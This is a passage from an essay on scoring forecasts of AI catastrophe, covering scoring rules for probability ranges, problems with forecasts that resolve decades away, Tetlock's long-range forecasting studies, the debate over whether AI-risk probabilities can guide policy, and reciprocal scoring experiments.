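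The last step, that the range is therefore more accurate, is the weakest. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler argue that the case for ranges rests on the quality of the evidence, not on accuracy. They imagine a historian who knows that President Chester Arthur wore mutton chops, and a second person who believes it only because he thinks every nineteenth-century president did. The historian has better grounds, but on this point the two beliefs are equally accurate. Similarly, a range may describe someone's evidence better than a single number without being closer to the truth. Scores compare forecasts with what happened, so it is hard to design a score that rewards people for describing their evidence well.

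### Acting on a range

One objection is that people still have to decide whether to act. Suppose a government is considering a precaution that is worthwhile only if the risk of extinction is above 1%. Officials cannot tell from a range of 0.38% to 3% whether to take it. Those who plan for the worst will use the 3% and take the precaution, while others may use the lower end and not take it. Either way, they need a rule for getting from the range to a decision, and the forecaster has not provided one. A defender of ranges can reply that officials given only a forecast of 0.8% would not have seen how much the decision depended on a guess. That is a good reason to give a range as well as a number, but a weaker reason to leave the number out.

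The other main objection is that no result can show a range to be wrong. This is less true over many forecasts. If someone says "5% to 50%" for each of 100 unrelated events and 70 of them happen, the range was almost certainly wrong. But any total from about 5 to 50 would be compatible with it, and the outcome of a single question about catastrophe can't show that it was wrong.

### The impossibility result

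Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane tried to extend the Brier score to ranges in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* (2011 conference paper; journal version 2012). They started with a rule that applies the Brier score to whichever end of the range is closer to the outcome, which is the upper end if the event happens and the lower end if it doesn't. A forecast of 5% to 50% would get 0.25 if the event happened and 0.0025 if it didn't, compared with 0.53 and 0.08 for a forecast of 27.5%, the midpoint. But a forecast of 0% to 100% gets a perfect 0 whatever happens, so forecasters would get the best score by always giving that range.

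The obvious fix is to penalize ranges for their width. In one of their examples the penalty equals the width, so a forecast of 25% to 75% scores 0.0625 + 0.5 = 0.5625 whatever happens, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25. Someone whose honest forecast is 25% to 75% will therefore always get a better (lower) score by saying 50%.

A smaller charge creates a different problem. The table shows the scores if the charge is a quarter of the width. Lower scores are better, and each total is the same whether or not the event happens.

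| Report | Brier score of the favourable end | Charge for width | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 40% to 60% | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 25% to 75% | 0.0625 | 0.125 | 0.1875 |
| 0% to 100% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Anyone whose range is centred on 50% should now say "25% to 75%", even if they know they are forecasting the toss of a fair coin. Changing the penalty changes the width they should report, but that width is still the same for someone who knows the coin is fair and someone who knows nothing about the event.

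Seidenfeld and colleagues proved that no continuous scoring rule that gives a single number can be strictly proper for ranges. A rough version of the argument starts with the two possible penalties for every report, one if the event happens and one if it doesn't. If one report's penalties are at least as low as another's in both cases, nobody has a reason to make the other report, even if it is what they believe. To avoid this, any report that does better than another if the event happens must do worse if it doesn't, so all the pairs of penalties lie along one downward-sloping curve. Single probabilities fit on a curve because they vary in only one way, but the lower and upper ends of a range can move separately, so a continuous score can't fit all ranges onto a curve without giving some different ranges the same pair of penalties.

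Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler set out what has to give. They assume that if a report is acceptable, so is any other that does at least as well whatever happens. A scoring rule for ranges then can't have all of these properties:

- the score is a single number
- it depends only on the report and on whether the event happened
- small changes to the range make only small changes to the score
- whatever range a forecaster believes, reporting it is better by their own lights than any other report.

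Dropping the requirement that small changes in a forecast make only small changes in its score hardly helps, because the score would then have to jump almost everywhere. Allowing infinite penalties doesn't help either. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler would weaken the last property, so that an honest report is always among the best but others may tie with it. They prove that, under a few further conditions, any such rule must score a range as it would score some single number inside it, such as the midpoint. Scoring the midpoint would stop forecasters from using a range to protect themselves from a bad score, but "0% to 100%" would always tie with "50%", so they would have no incentive to report the range.

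Joyce would rather give up the single number. Seidenfeld and colleagues show how to score a range when forecasters judge each report by its worst expected score across their range. These forecasters will honestly report their lower end under one modified Brier score and their upper end under another. Adding the two scores removes the incentive to be honest, because someone with no idea at all would get a penalty of 2 for "0% to 100%" and only 1.5 for "50%". The solution is to compare reports on the lower-end score first and use the upper-end score only to break ties. Ties would be rare on a tournament leaderboard, though, so the upper ends would almost never affect who won.

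### Konek's rules

Konek (2019), in *IP Scoring Rules*, argues that a good rule should make some ranges lose. Wide ranges are better at avoiding error and narrow ones are better at pinning down the truth, so the best range depends on how much someone cares about each. Konek's penalty is

α × (score of the best number in the range) + (1 − α) × (score of the worst)

where the best number is the one closest to what happened. A forecaster with a high α mainly wants the range to include an accurate number, and one with a low α mainly wants it to exclude inaccurate ones. If α is 0.5 or less, every genuine range loses to some single number. If α is 0.7 and the underlying rule is the Brier score, a forecast of 30% to 70% scores 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 whatever happens, which beats the 0.25 for saying 50%.

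When α is 0.7, a range that starts at 10% ends at about 38%, and one that starts at 20% ends at about 58%. In both cases the odds at the upper end are about 5.4 times the odds at the lower end. Once α is fixed, either end of the range determines the other. A range of 5% to 50% corresponds to an α of about 0.81.

Konek accepts that two people with the same evidence may give different ranges because one wants to avoid error more than the other. This is hard to reconcile with the original argument for ranges, in which the width was supposed to show how thin the evidence was. On Konek's view, someone with an α of 0.7 who has tossed a coin thousands of times and knows it is fair should still say "30% to 70%".

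An organiser would have to tailor the rule to each forecaster to get honest reports. Konek points out that ordinary scores need tailoring too. Suppose someone has only £3, values each extra pound less than the last, and believes that three outcomes have probabilities of 10%, 20% and 70%. If Brier penalties come out of their £3, they will report about 14%, 24% and 62%. Organisers can mostly avoid that distortion by keeping the stakes small. But to use Konek's rules, they would first have to find out each forecaster's α, and they could not rank forecasters with different values of α on one scale. Forecasters who wanted to avoid accountability could also claim a higher α than they really had.

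### Scoring the decision

In *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, Fröhlich and Williamson (2024) argue that evaluating a range requires knowing what decision it is for and how the data arise. In their approach, the user of a forecast takes the action with the smallest worst-case expected loss across the range, and the forecaster's score is the resulting loss. The outcomes may come from several sources with different probabilities, and forecasts are compared by their average loss under the worst source. By this measure, reporting the true set of probabilities is at least as good as any other fixed forecast, but a single number can sometimes do equally well.

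They also find that the forecast with the best score may not be calibrated. They explain calibration by imagining that the forecaster sells insurance against the user's losses, at a price based on the forecast. The forecaster is calibrated if the price is just enough to cover the losses in the worst case. For ordinary probabilities, the forecast with the best expected score also gives the right price. For sets of probabilities, the forecast with the best score can give a price that is too low.

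One experiment compared two ways of predicting whether people in 50 US states had a job. The first fitted a separate model to each state and reported all 50 probabilities as a set. The second gave a single probability and was trained to do as well as possible in the worst state. When wrongly predicting that someone had no job counted as a loss of 0.7 and the opposite mistake as a loss of 0.3, the single probability had an average loss of 0.105 in its worst state, against 0.127 for the set. But across the experiments, single probabilities sometimes badly underestimated the actual losses, while the sets almost never did. A government might therefore want a single probability for choosing an AI policy and a set for judging how badly the policy could turn out. Ordinary tournaments don't specify a decision or the loss from each mistake, and a question about 2100 has only one outcome, so there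 is no equivalent of the 50 states to compare.

Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) argue in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* that the impossibility result arises because forecasters don't know how anyone will use their range. They propose that the decision maker tell the forecaster in advance how they will combine the probabilities, then pay a fixed fee plus a share of the benefit from the decision. But if the decision maker always averages the two ends, a forecaster who believes "5% to 50%" can report 27.5% and expect the same payment. Singh and colleagues therefore have the decision maker announce the odds of using each of many methods for combining the probabilities, then pick one at random by those odds after receiving the report.

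A simple version uses a coin toss to choose which end of the range gets a Brier score, the lower end for heads and the upper end for tails. A forecaster who honestly reports 5% to 50% expects a penalty of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 after heads and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 after tails, an average of about 0.15. If they instead give 27.5% for both ends, the average is about 0.20.

This calculation requires the forecaster to treat the event as 5% likely after heads and 50% likely after tails, although the coin has no effect on the event. Singh and colleagues get this result by assuming that forecasters use the decision maker's method to resolve their own uncertainty. Someone who leans towards 20% would do best to give 20% for both ends of the range. The scheme therefore suits people who have no number of their own and are willing to use someone else's rule for choosing one. A tournament could easily add the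 coin toss, but it has no way to make forecasters think like this.

### Options for a forecaster without one number

Lewis (2020), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, recommends giving a best guess together with how much it might change. In one example, a forecaster says 37% and would expect to move up or down by a factor of two after another hour's thought. An organiser can score the 37% in the usual way, then ask again after the hour to see how much the forecast moved. This method also distinguishes between the two people with the coin, who both say 50%, because only the one who has never seen the coin expects to revise that estimate after a few dozen tosses. It is probably the best option for most forecasters, because it conveys how thin the evidence is without giving them two numbers to choose between later.

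If the two ends of the range come from different scenarios, the forecaster can state the scenarios. For example, a forecaster might give a catastrophe a 5% chance if governments agree on strict limits for AI and a 50% chance if they don't. If the forecaster also gives an 80% chance of agreement, the overall forecast is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 50% = 14%.

Another possibility is to offer bets. *Imprecise Probability I* interprets the ends of a range as a buying price and a selling price. A forecaster who believes "5% to 50%" would pay up to 5 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the event happens, and would sell one for 50 cents or more. This makes it risky to give too narrow a range, but does less to discourage giving too wide a range. As Seidenfeld and colleagues point out, someone can pretend to be less certain than they are to get better prices.

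A forecaster who still wants to publish a range can choose one number inside it in advance to be scored. This is better than letting an organiser score the midpoint, especially when the probabilities are small. The midpoint of "0.01% to 10%" is about 5%, but a forecaster who thinks in multiples might choose 0.3%, which is about 30 times the lower end and a thirtieth of the upper.

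## Scoring questions that resolve in decades, or never

The proofs that a proper scoring rule rewards honesty assume that the forecast doesn't change the outcome and that the forecaster will care about the score when it arrives. Both assumptions are doubtful for forecasts of AI catastrophe by 2100. Some obstacles to scoring these forecasts mean that an honest report no longer has the best expected score. With others, honesty still has the best expected score, but the scores are nearly useless for improving forecasts or deciding whom to trust.

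A small change to the Brier score helps to tell these apart. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p, and that each point of penalty matters to them by an amount a if the event happens and b if it doesn't. If they report q, their expected loss is ap(1 − q)² + b(1 − p)q², which is smallest when

q = ap ÷ (ap + b(1 − p))

If a and b are equal, the best report is p, as usual. Otherwise the forecaster does better by reporting something they don't believe.

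### Late and weak rewards

Delay does not distort forecasts if the organiser settles every score on the same date. A penalty in 2100 matters less to a forecaster than one today, but the penalties for "yes" and "no" shrink in the same proportion. Forecasts are distorted if the organiser scores a "yes" as soon as the catastrophe happens but a "no" only at the deadline. Consider someone who discounts the future by 3% a year, puts the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and expects that any catastrophe would come in about 2045. A penalty in 2045 matters about five times as much to them as one in 2100, so they minimise their expected discounted penalty by reporting 56% instead of 20%.

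The remaining incentive is very weak, though. Suppose an organiser in 2026 promises to deduct $1,000 for each Brier point. A forecaster who believes 20% but reports 10% adds 0.01 to their expected penalty, which is $10 in 2100, or about $1.10 today at the same discount rate. Reporting 20% still minimises the expected penalty, but even slight embarrassment about giving that number would outweigh $1.10. The money also doesn't pay for much research. *Hurdles of using forecasting* notes that platforms pay forecasters badly or not at all, so most are hobbyists, and many leave as their careers advance.

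Late feedback also stops people from learning. Short-range forecasters may pick up habits, such as expecting things to change slowly, that help with questions about next year but hurt with questions about 2060, and they would not discover the harm for decades.

### One-off and very unlikely events

A proper scoring rule works even for an event that can happen only once, because the proof that it rewards honest forecasts uses only the forecaster's own probability for a single question. Judging the forecaster afterwards is harder, because an unlikely event usually doesn't happen, and whoever gave it the lowest probability then scores slightly better.

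*Hurdles of using forecasting* describes a world with a 2% chance of a large catastrophe each year. A forecaster who says 2% every year is exactly right, but until the first catastrophe, their record will be worse than that of a rival who says almost zero. There is a 67% chance that it will still be worse after 20 years. Under the log score, one catastrophe would put the accurate forecaster ahead. If the rival had been saying 0.1%, that catastrophe would outweigh about 150 quiet years. If the catastrophe were human extinction, nobody would be left to update the scores.

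### Forecasts that change the outcome

If people act on a forecast, their response can make every possible forecast wrong. Suppose the risk of a catastrophe is 20% if a government does nothing and 2% if it takes precautions, and that it takes precautions whenever the published forecast is at least 10%. Any forecast of 10% or more then lowers the risk to 2%, and any lower forecast leaves it at 20%, so no forecast matches the risk that results from it. The best expected Brier score, 0.026, goes to a forecast of exactly 10%, even though the risk is then 2%.

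Organisers can instead ask for two forecasts, one for each policy. Karger and colleagues call the difference between them "absolute risk mitigation", and here it is 18 percentage points. Only the forecast for the chosen policy will resolve. The problem is negligible for an anonymous participant in a large tournament, but more serious for a tournament's published median or for a famous researcher whose forecast reaches ministers.

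### When nobody is left to keep score

Scoring gives forecasters no incentive to report their true probability of extinction. A forecaster who won't exist if the event happens has no reason to mind the penalty for missing it, so a is zero and the best report is 0%, whatever they believe. *Hurdles of using forecasting* describes the same problem with a good outcome. If a question asks whether AI will bring unimaginable wealth, forecasters do better by answering "no", because a prize would be worth little to people who already had everything.

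One way round this is to pay the pessimist first. A sceptic hands over $100 now, and the pessimist repays it with interest in 2100 if humanity survives. Someone who thinks extinction has a 20% chance should be willing to promise 25% more than someone who is sure of survival. But over 74 years, that adds only 0.3 percentage points to the annual interest rate. Ordinary doubts about whether the pessimist's heirs will pay could easily affect the rate more.

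### 20% against 0.12%

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports two groups' median forecasts for an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. The group worried about AI gave 20%, and the group of sceptics gave 0.12%. How much evidence an outcome provides depends on how probable each group said it was, so even honest forecasts may never be tested much.

The sceptics gave a 99.88% chance that no catastrophe would happen, and the worried group gave 80%. If none happens, the evidence favours the sceptics by about 1.25 to 1. A reader who had found the two forecasts equally credible would now give the sceptics' forecast a 56% chance of being the better one. If the catastrophe does happen, the ratio is 20% to 0.12%, or about 167 to 1 in favour of the worried group, though there may be nobody left to score the forecasts. The sceptics would need 14 unrelated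 catastrophes, each with this same pair of forecasts, not to happen before non-events alone brought the odds to 20 to 1 in their favour.

The question can also resolve "yes" without extinction, because the definition includes a collapse in which the population stays below 1 million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. People could survive such a collapse, but no one could confirm the result until the million years had passed.

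Survival to 2030 is even weaker evidence, and how weak depends on when the worried forecaster expected the danger. In the table, the forecast is always 20% by 2100, but the amount of that risk that falls before 2030 varies.

| Risk expected by 2030 | Evidence from survival, in favour of 0.12% | What the 20% should become |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 to 1 | 20% |
| 2 points (same risk every year since 2023) | 1.02 to 1 | 18% |
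| 5 points | 1.05 to 1 | 16% |
| 10 points | 1.11 to 1 | 11% |
| All 20 points | 1.25 to 1 | 0% |

A forecaster who publishes only the total probability for 2100 can wait until 2030 to decide which row matches their forecast. If they had published a probability for each date, readers could have held them to those numbers.

The two groups seem to expect the danger at very different times. Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, which participants did not have to consider bad. The worried group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The groups were much closer on the probability of a wider set of harms over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population or very low human wellbeing, with medians of 40% and 30%. The worried group put most of that risk before 2100, while the sceptics spread theirs more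 evenly. If none of these harms occurred by 2100, that would count against the worried group's timing, but it would be a poor test of whether AI is dangerous in the long run, which the sceptics don't deny.

### Forecasts checked after 25 years

Direct evidence about long-range accuracy is scarce. In 2015 Philip Tetlock wrote that there was no evidence anyone could predict geopolitics or economics ten years ahead, beyond the obvious and some lucky hits. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues have since scored some old forecasts that could not be fully checked until 2022.

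Thirteen people made forecasts in 1988, and 34 did so in 1997. Both groups estimated the probability that each of 21 candidates, mostly countries, would declare itself a nuclear power and prove it with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether a region would secede or a border between countries would change. The researchers chose these subjects because they change slowly, but not so slowly that "no change" is always right. People counted as experts if they said they had worked or written on the subject. The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better.

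| Subject and forecaster | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, experts | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons, others | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons, base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders, experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders, others | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders, base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The base-rate forecasts had an unfair advantage because they used the frequencies that actually occurred, which nobody knew in 1988 or 1997. People still beat them on 25-year forecasts. Errors grew about two and a half times as fast on border questions as on nuclear weapons questions, and expertise on borders did not help.

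In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues measured how well forecasts about nuclear weapons and borders separated events that happened from events that didn't. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened had been given a higher probability than a randomly chosen event that didn't, so guessing would score 0.5. On nuclear weapons, nuclear experts scored 0.98 at five years and 0.97 at 25, while the other forecasters fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, both groups fell from about 0.86 to 0.75. For Pakistan, North Korea and India, the three countries that did go nuclear, the nuclear experts' average forecasts at 25 years were between 71% and 75%, compared with between 51% and 54% for the non-experts.

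The political scientist Daniel Treisman suggests that expertise helps where causes are regular but not obvious. Building a nuclear bomb requires particular technology and a government that thinks the benefits outweigh the sanctions, so a specialist can check whether a country meets each condition. Borders change for too many different reasons for a specialist to use the same method.

These results are better than many people would have predicted, but they don't show much about AI. The five "yes" outcomes on nuclear weapons at 25 years came from only three countries, because two of the countries were on both lists. The forecasts also covered easy cases such as Sweden and Brazil, although the experts kept their lead when the researchers counted only the hard ones. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country and had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, rounding anything below about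 5% down to zero. As a result, 65% of the answers were zero. The scale could not record the difference between 1% and 0.01%, the kind of difference that separates many forecasts of extinction.

The 1997 group also forecast whether anyone would use a nuclear weapon in combat, a question much more like AI catastrophe. The nuclear experts gave an average probability of 5% for the next ten years, against 13% for everyone else, and scored better because no attack happened. If one had happened before 2007, the experts' average Brier score over the 10- and 25-year questions would have been 0.85, worse than the non-experts' 0.73. Tetlock and colleagues accept that a single attack would have ruined the experts' reputation. Over 100 years the two groups' averages were 40% and 42%, so the experts' better record does not help anyone choose between the forecasts for 2097.

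Tetlock and colleagues also extrapolated their results with a fitted curve. It suggests that the nuclear experts' forecasts would still beat always saying 50% at a horizon of 100 years, while forecasts about borders would lose that advantage soon after 50 years. But the curve is based on three horizons, and always saying 50% is easy to beat when events are rare. On nuclear weapons at 25 years, always saying "no change" would have scored 0.12, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50%.

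Without knowing the outcome, scorers can check whether a forecaster's probabilities for different periods are consistent with each other. Someone who gives an event a 20% chance over five years, and thinks the risk is constant, should give it 36% over ten years and 67% over 25. Most forecasters' probabilities rose more slowly than this, and the nuclear experts came closest. An organiser could run the same check on AI forecasts now, if forecasters also said whether they expected the yearly risk to rise or fall.

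### Reputational bets and records of excuses

Tetlock and colleagues doubt that more data alone would settle the argument about long-range forecasting, because skeptics can call any success a fluke and proponents can blame any failure on poor conditions. The researchers therefore propose "reputational bets", in which both sides help design a study, state in advance the results they expect, and say how far each result would change their minds.

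In their example, sceptics expect expertise to make no difference beyond five years, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Their opponents expect an effect of 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.15. If both expectations follow a bell curve, a new study that found an effect of 0.4, as the nuclear forecasts did, would favour the opponents by about 800 to 1. An effect of zero would favour the sceptics by nearly 4 to 1. Both sides would risk being shown wrong by the end of the study, a risk they don't face in an argument about 2100.

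The loser may still make excuses, so the researchers would add a "Lakatosian scorecard", named after Imre Lakatos, a philosopher who thought a research programme should lead to new discoveries, not just patch its own failures. Reviewers would grade each side on "Threat Deflection" (how forcefully it dismisses awkward findings) and "Generativity" (whether its explanations lead to new, testable predictions). They would not treat an excuse as cheating in itself. Someone who blames a failure on rushed forecasters, and then predicts how much more accurate forecasters will be when rested, would score high on both. Reviewers would give the worst grade to people who back out of a bet without offering anything testable.

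Tetlock and colleagues admit that the grades depend on judgment, and they have not shown that reviewers from rival camps would agree on them. Scorecards would be most useful for forecasters who make predictions about the next few years, because someone whose only forecast is for 2100 has no failed prediction to excuse yet.

### Are the numbers fit for policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against relying on these forecasts in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They start from the principle that a state owes people reasons when it restricts what they may do, for example by banning the open release of AI models. In their view, a probability alone is not enough, because someone must be able to explain where it came from.

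Narayanan and Kapoor then argue that each possible explanation fails. Insurers get probabilities from past cases, but there are no past cases of human extinction by AI. People have proposed the extinction of animals or the industrial revolution as comparisons, and Narayanan and Kapoor reply that neither shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. A good theory can make up for missing cases. Astronomers can estimate the risk from giant asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls with size, but nobody has a comparable theory for AI.

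That leaves personal judgment, which varies enormously. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a quarter of AI experts put extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and a quarter of superforecasters gave figures at least a hundred times lower. A forecaster's record of predicting elections doesn't show skill at forecasting extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor's last premise is that scores can't detect people who exaggerate small risks. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. They calculate that reliably identifying the better forecaster would take about 100 million forecasts with the log score and about a trillion with the Brier score.

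Those figures are much too high for a well-designed test. Narayanan and Kapoor have the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck about which events happen outweighs the difference between them. If both answer the same questions, roughly 100,000 are enough under either rule. Only the thousand or so with true probabilities below 1% matter, so an organiser could ask just those. A thousand unrelated questions about rare events is a lot, but it is possible. It is harder to tell whether skill on those questions would carry over to AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument still holds on that point.

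They also suspect that the published estimates are too high. They say that people who fear AI are more likely to study it or take up forecasting, and that the infinite penalty for a wrong 0% makes it rational to report the upper end of one's range. The first point is plausible, but the second goes too far, because a proper scoring rule rewards reporting the average of the range. Someone who finds 0.1%, 1% and 10% equally believable should report 3.7%, which is well above 1% but well below 10%.

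They conclude that governments should choose policies that help whether the risk is large or negligible, and should not restrict AI development. They do not object to forecasting extinction as an academic exercise.

Molly Hickman, who worked at Metaculus, replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024) that a decision still depends on a probability even if the people making it refuse to state one. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI would probably increase existential risk, which is itself a forecast, and Hickman asks by how much. A government that declines to act also relies on some view of the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor partly answer this by putting the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit people's freedom, but a principle about who must justify a policy is not evidence that the risk is low.

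Hickman's other main reply is that numbers expose disagreements. She imagines one person who gives AI extinction a one-in-a-million chance and another who gives it 10%. Both would worry more after an AI-assisted cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. The first person gives such an attack a 1% chance and would raise their extinction estimate to one in a thousand if it happened. The second gives it an 80% chance and would raise theirs only to 10.2%.

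Although Hickman didn't intend it, the first person's numbers in the example contradict each other. A 1% chance of an attack, with a one-in-a-thousand chance that it leads to extinction, already gives a risk of one in 100,000, ten times their total. If they had said "extremely unlikely" throughout, nobody could have caught the mistake. Finding such contradictions can rule out some people's estimates without waiting until 2100, though it doesn't show what the true risk is.

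Hickman also points to Metaculus forecasts of a Russian invasion of Ukraine. The forecast probability rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, while some commentators were still saying Russia would not invade. Russia invaded on 24 February. The forecasts gave useful warning of an event with no obvious base rate, but the forecasters were looking weeks ahead and had daily news to work with.

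Some researchers share the worry about single probabilities but still want to use numbers. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) recommends asking experts how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and, separately, how strong it is against one. The answers would show officials how much of a 25% forecast comes from ignorance, but they would be as hard to score as the probability ranges discussed earlier.

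### Should underestimates cost more?

If humanity can recover from a false alarm but not from extinction, it seems natural to penalize forecasters more for underestimating the risk than for overestimating it. Karger and colleagues report that some scholars want scoring rules to do this. Others reply that this would destroy the credibility of the forecasts.

Suppose an organiser multiplies the Brier penalty by ten whenever the event happens. According to the formula at the start of this section, a forecaster who thinks the event has a 20% chance should then report 71%, and one who thinks it has a 0.12% chance should report 1.2%. Readers could reverse the calculation if every forecaster responded exactly as the formula predicts. But some would ignore the incentive and others would overreact, and readers couldn't tell which forecasters had done which.

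Karger and colleagues want to keep a "firewall" between accuracy and advocacy. Forecasters should say what they believe, and policymakers should then decide how much worse it is to miss a catastrophe than to prepare for one that never comes. If officials think it is 99 times worse, they should take precautions when the risk is above 1%. A forecaster who believes the risk is 0.12% but reports the inflated 1.2% will lead them to act on a risk well below their threshold, because the forecaster and the officials have both adjusted for the greater harm of missing a catastrophe. Karger and colleagues add that if policymakers ignore any risk below 1%, researchers should teach them why small risks matter rather than change the forecasts.

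Their position allows a scoring rule that penalizes some errors more than others of the same size. If the true probability is 1%, the log score penalizes a forecast of 0.1% about five times as much as one of 1.9%, though both are off by 0.9 percentage points. Tetlock and colleagues recommend log scores for catastrophes partly for this reason. Reporting 1% still gives the best expected score, so forecasters have no incentive to exaggerate.

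## Scoring forecasters on how well they predict each other

Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100 against the outcome, but an organiser can score it the same day against the forecasts of other skilled people. Some forecasting researchers now run contests of this kind. They resemble the newspaper contest that John Maynard Keynes described in 1936, in which readers win by choosing the faces that most other readers will choose. Keynes compared investors to these readers as a criticism, because a reader who wants to win stops asking which faces are prettiest and thinks only about the other readers.

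Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, describe how to do this:

1. The organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records and divides them into two teams that can't communicate.
2. The members of each team research and discuss the question, then each of them predicts the other team's median forecast.
3. The organiser compares each prediction with that median and pays more for smaller errors.

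Each person gives a single number as both their own forecast and their prediction of the other team's forecasts. The hope is that the best way to predict careful people is to work out what a careful person would conclude.

Suppose the question is whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100, and team B's median is 6%. A member of team A who said 5% misses by one percentage point and gets a squared-error penalty of 0.0001. A teammate who said 20% misses by 14 points and gets 0.0196. Both collect their money within days, whether or not humanity survives to 2100, so they have no reason to discount it.

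Suppose careful research would support a figure of 10%, but everybody assumes the other team will say 1% because it sounds sensible. All 24 people say 1%, so both medians are 1%, everyone gets a perfect score of zero, and the organiser sees two independent teams in complete agreement. Anyone who did the research and reported 10% would get a penalty of 0.0081 and come last.

### When honest effort pays

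Game theorists call a set of forecasts an equilibrium if nobody can improve their score by changing only their own forecast. Agreement on 1% and agreement on 10% are both equilibria, so the organiser has to get forecasters to expect the careful answer from each other.

Karger and colleagues illustrate the problem with Anna, Bob and Charlie, who have to say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can say 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win a prize only if all three give the same number. Agreeing on any of the three numbers is therefore an equilibrium. The researchers then suppose that Anna always does the modelling, that Bob and Charlie know someone will, and that everyone who does it reaches the same answer. They conclude that the only equilibrium is then for all three to say 500 million.

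One honest person isn't enough to give everyone else a reason to do the work. If Bob expects Charlie to say 0, he can't make the three numbers match, so he has no reason to try. One honest person matters even less when the target is a team's median. If 11 of the 12 people on a team say 0, the median is 0, and the other team does best to say 0 too. Forecasters therefore have a reason to do the work only if they expect most of the other team to do it.

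Forecasters also have to expect the other team to be unbiased, because someone who thinks the other team is too relaxed about AI will get the best score by giving equally relaxed forecasts. In their 2022 plan for tournaments on existential risk, Karger and colleagues imagine forecasters who decide that the other side are "crazy China hawks" and copy the views they expect from them. Their remedy is to use superforecasters, whose opinions on a new question are hard to guess. This remedy is now weaker for AI risk, because the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament published the superforecasters' medians. Anyone asked to predict the superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2100 can give the published figure of 0.38%.

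Private information causes a different distortion. Suppose a forecaster would have said 2%, like everyone else, but has found evidence that justifies 10%. If they think there is a 25% chance that the other team has found it too, their best report is 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%. The researchers propose using large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the evidence, the chance that all of them miss it is about 0.5%. But this doesn't help with evidence that outsiders can't find, such as unpublished test results inside an AI company.

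Friends on opposite teams could also agree on a number in advance. Organisers can make this harder by keeping the teams anonymous, or by using several teams and comparing each person with randomly chosen members of the other teams. They can discourage laziness by requiring visible contributions to the discussion and giving separate prizes for well-argued reasons. These measures don't stop people on different teams from independently taking the same shortcut, such as asking the same AI model for a number.

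### Two experiments

In June 2021 the researchers tested whether people forecast as well when they aim to predict other forecasters' answers as when they aim to predict the truth. They recruited 1,479 people online and kept 1,284 after excluding those who, for example, failed attention checks or finished in under 15 minutes. Participants forecast ten quantities for 30 June, less than four weeks ahead, including the oil price, new COVID-19 cases in India and the temperature in New York's Central Park.

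The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three groups. In the first, the five people whose forecasts came closest to the outcomes would each win $100. In the second, the same prizes went to the five whose forecasts came closest to those of a panel of 17 superforecasters, who answered the same questions and competed on accuracy. The third was a control group that had a lottery for the prizes, so accuracy didn't affect who won.

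The table gives each group's median error, measured in standard deviations from the control group's average. Lower is better. The control group's median is below zero because a few very bad forecasters raised its average.

| Group | People | Error of best guesses | Error of full ranges | Median minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery (control) | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Prize for matching outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
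| Prize for matching superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

The group that tried to predict the outcomes and the group that tried to predict the superforecasters' answers both clearly beat the control group. Their scores did not differ significantly on best guesses, but the group predicting outcomes did slightly better on full ranges, which included each person's 5th and 95th percentiles.

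This is good evidence that predicting a skilled panel can motivate people about as well as predicting the truth. But the contest was not reciprocal, because the superforecasters were trying to predict real events rather than the other group's forecasts. Those events would happen within weeks, which tied the superforecasters' predictions firmly to reality. In a contest about 2100, each team would be trying to predict only the other team's forecasts.

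In the second experiment, in the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen highly accurate forecasters spent two weeks predicting how many Americans would die of COVID-19 that year and the next. They also predicted the death tolls if the government immediately adopted each of 13 policies or bundles of policies, such as a national mask mandate. Nobody can check most of those answers, because the policies were hypothetical. The prize depended on how close each person came to the other team's median.

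The teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83 for deaths prevented in 2020. Later research supported parts of the ranking, such as the low position of a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people. It gave less support to the forecasters' favourite single policy, a three-week stay-at-home order, though the version they considered was unusually strict.

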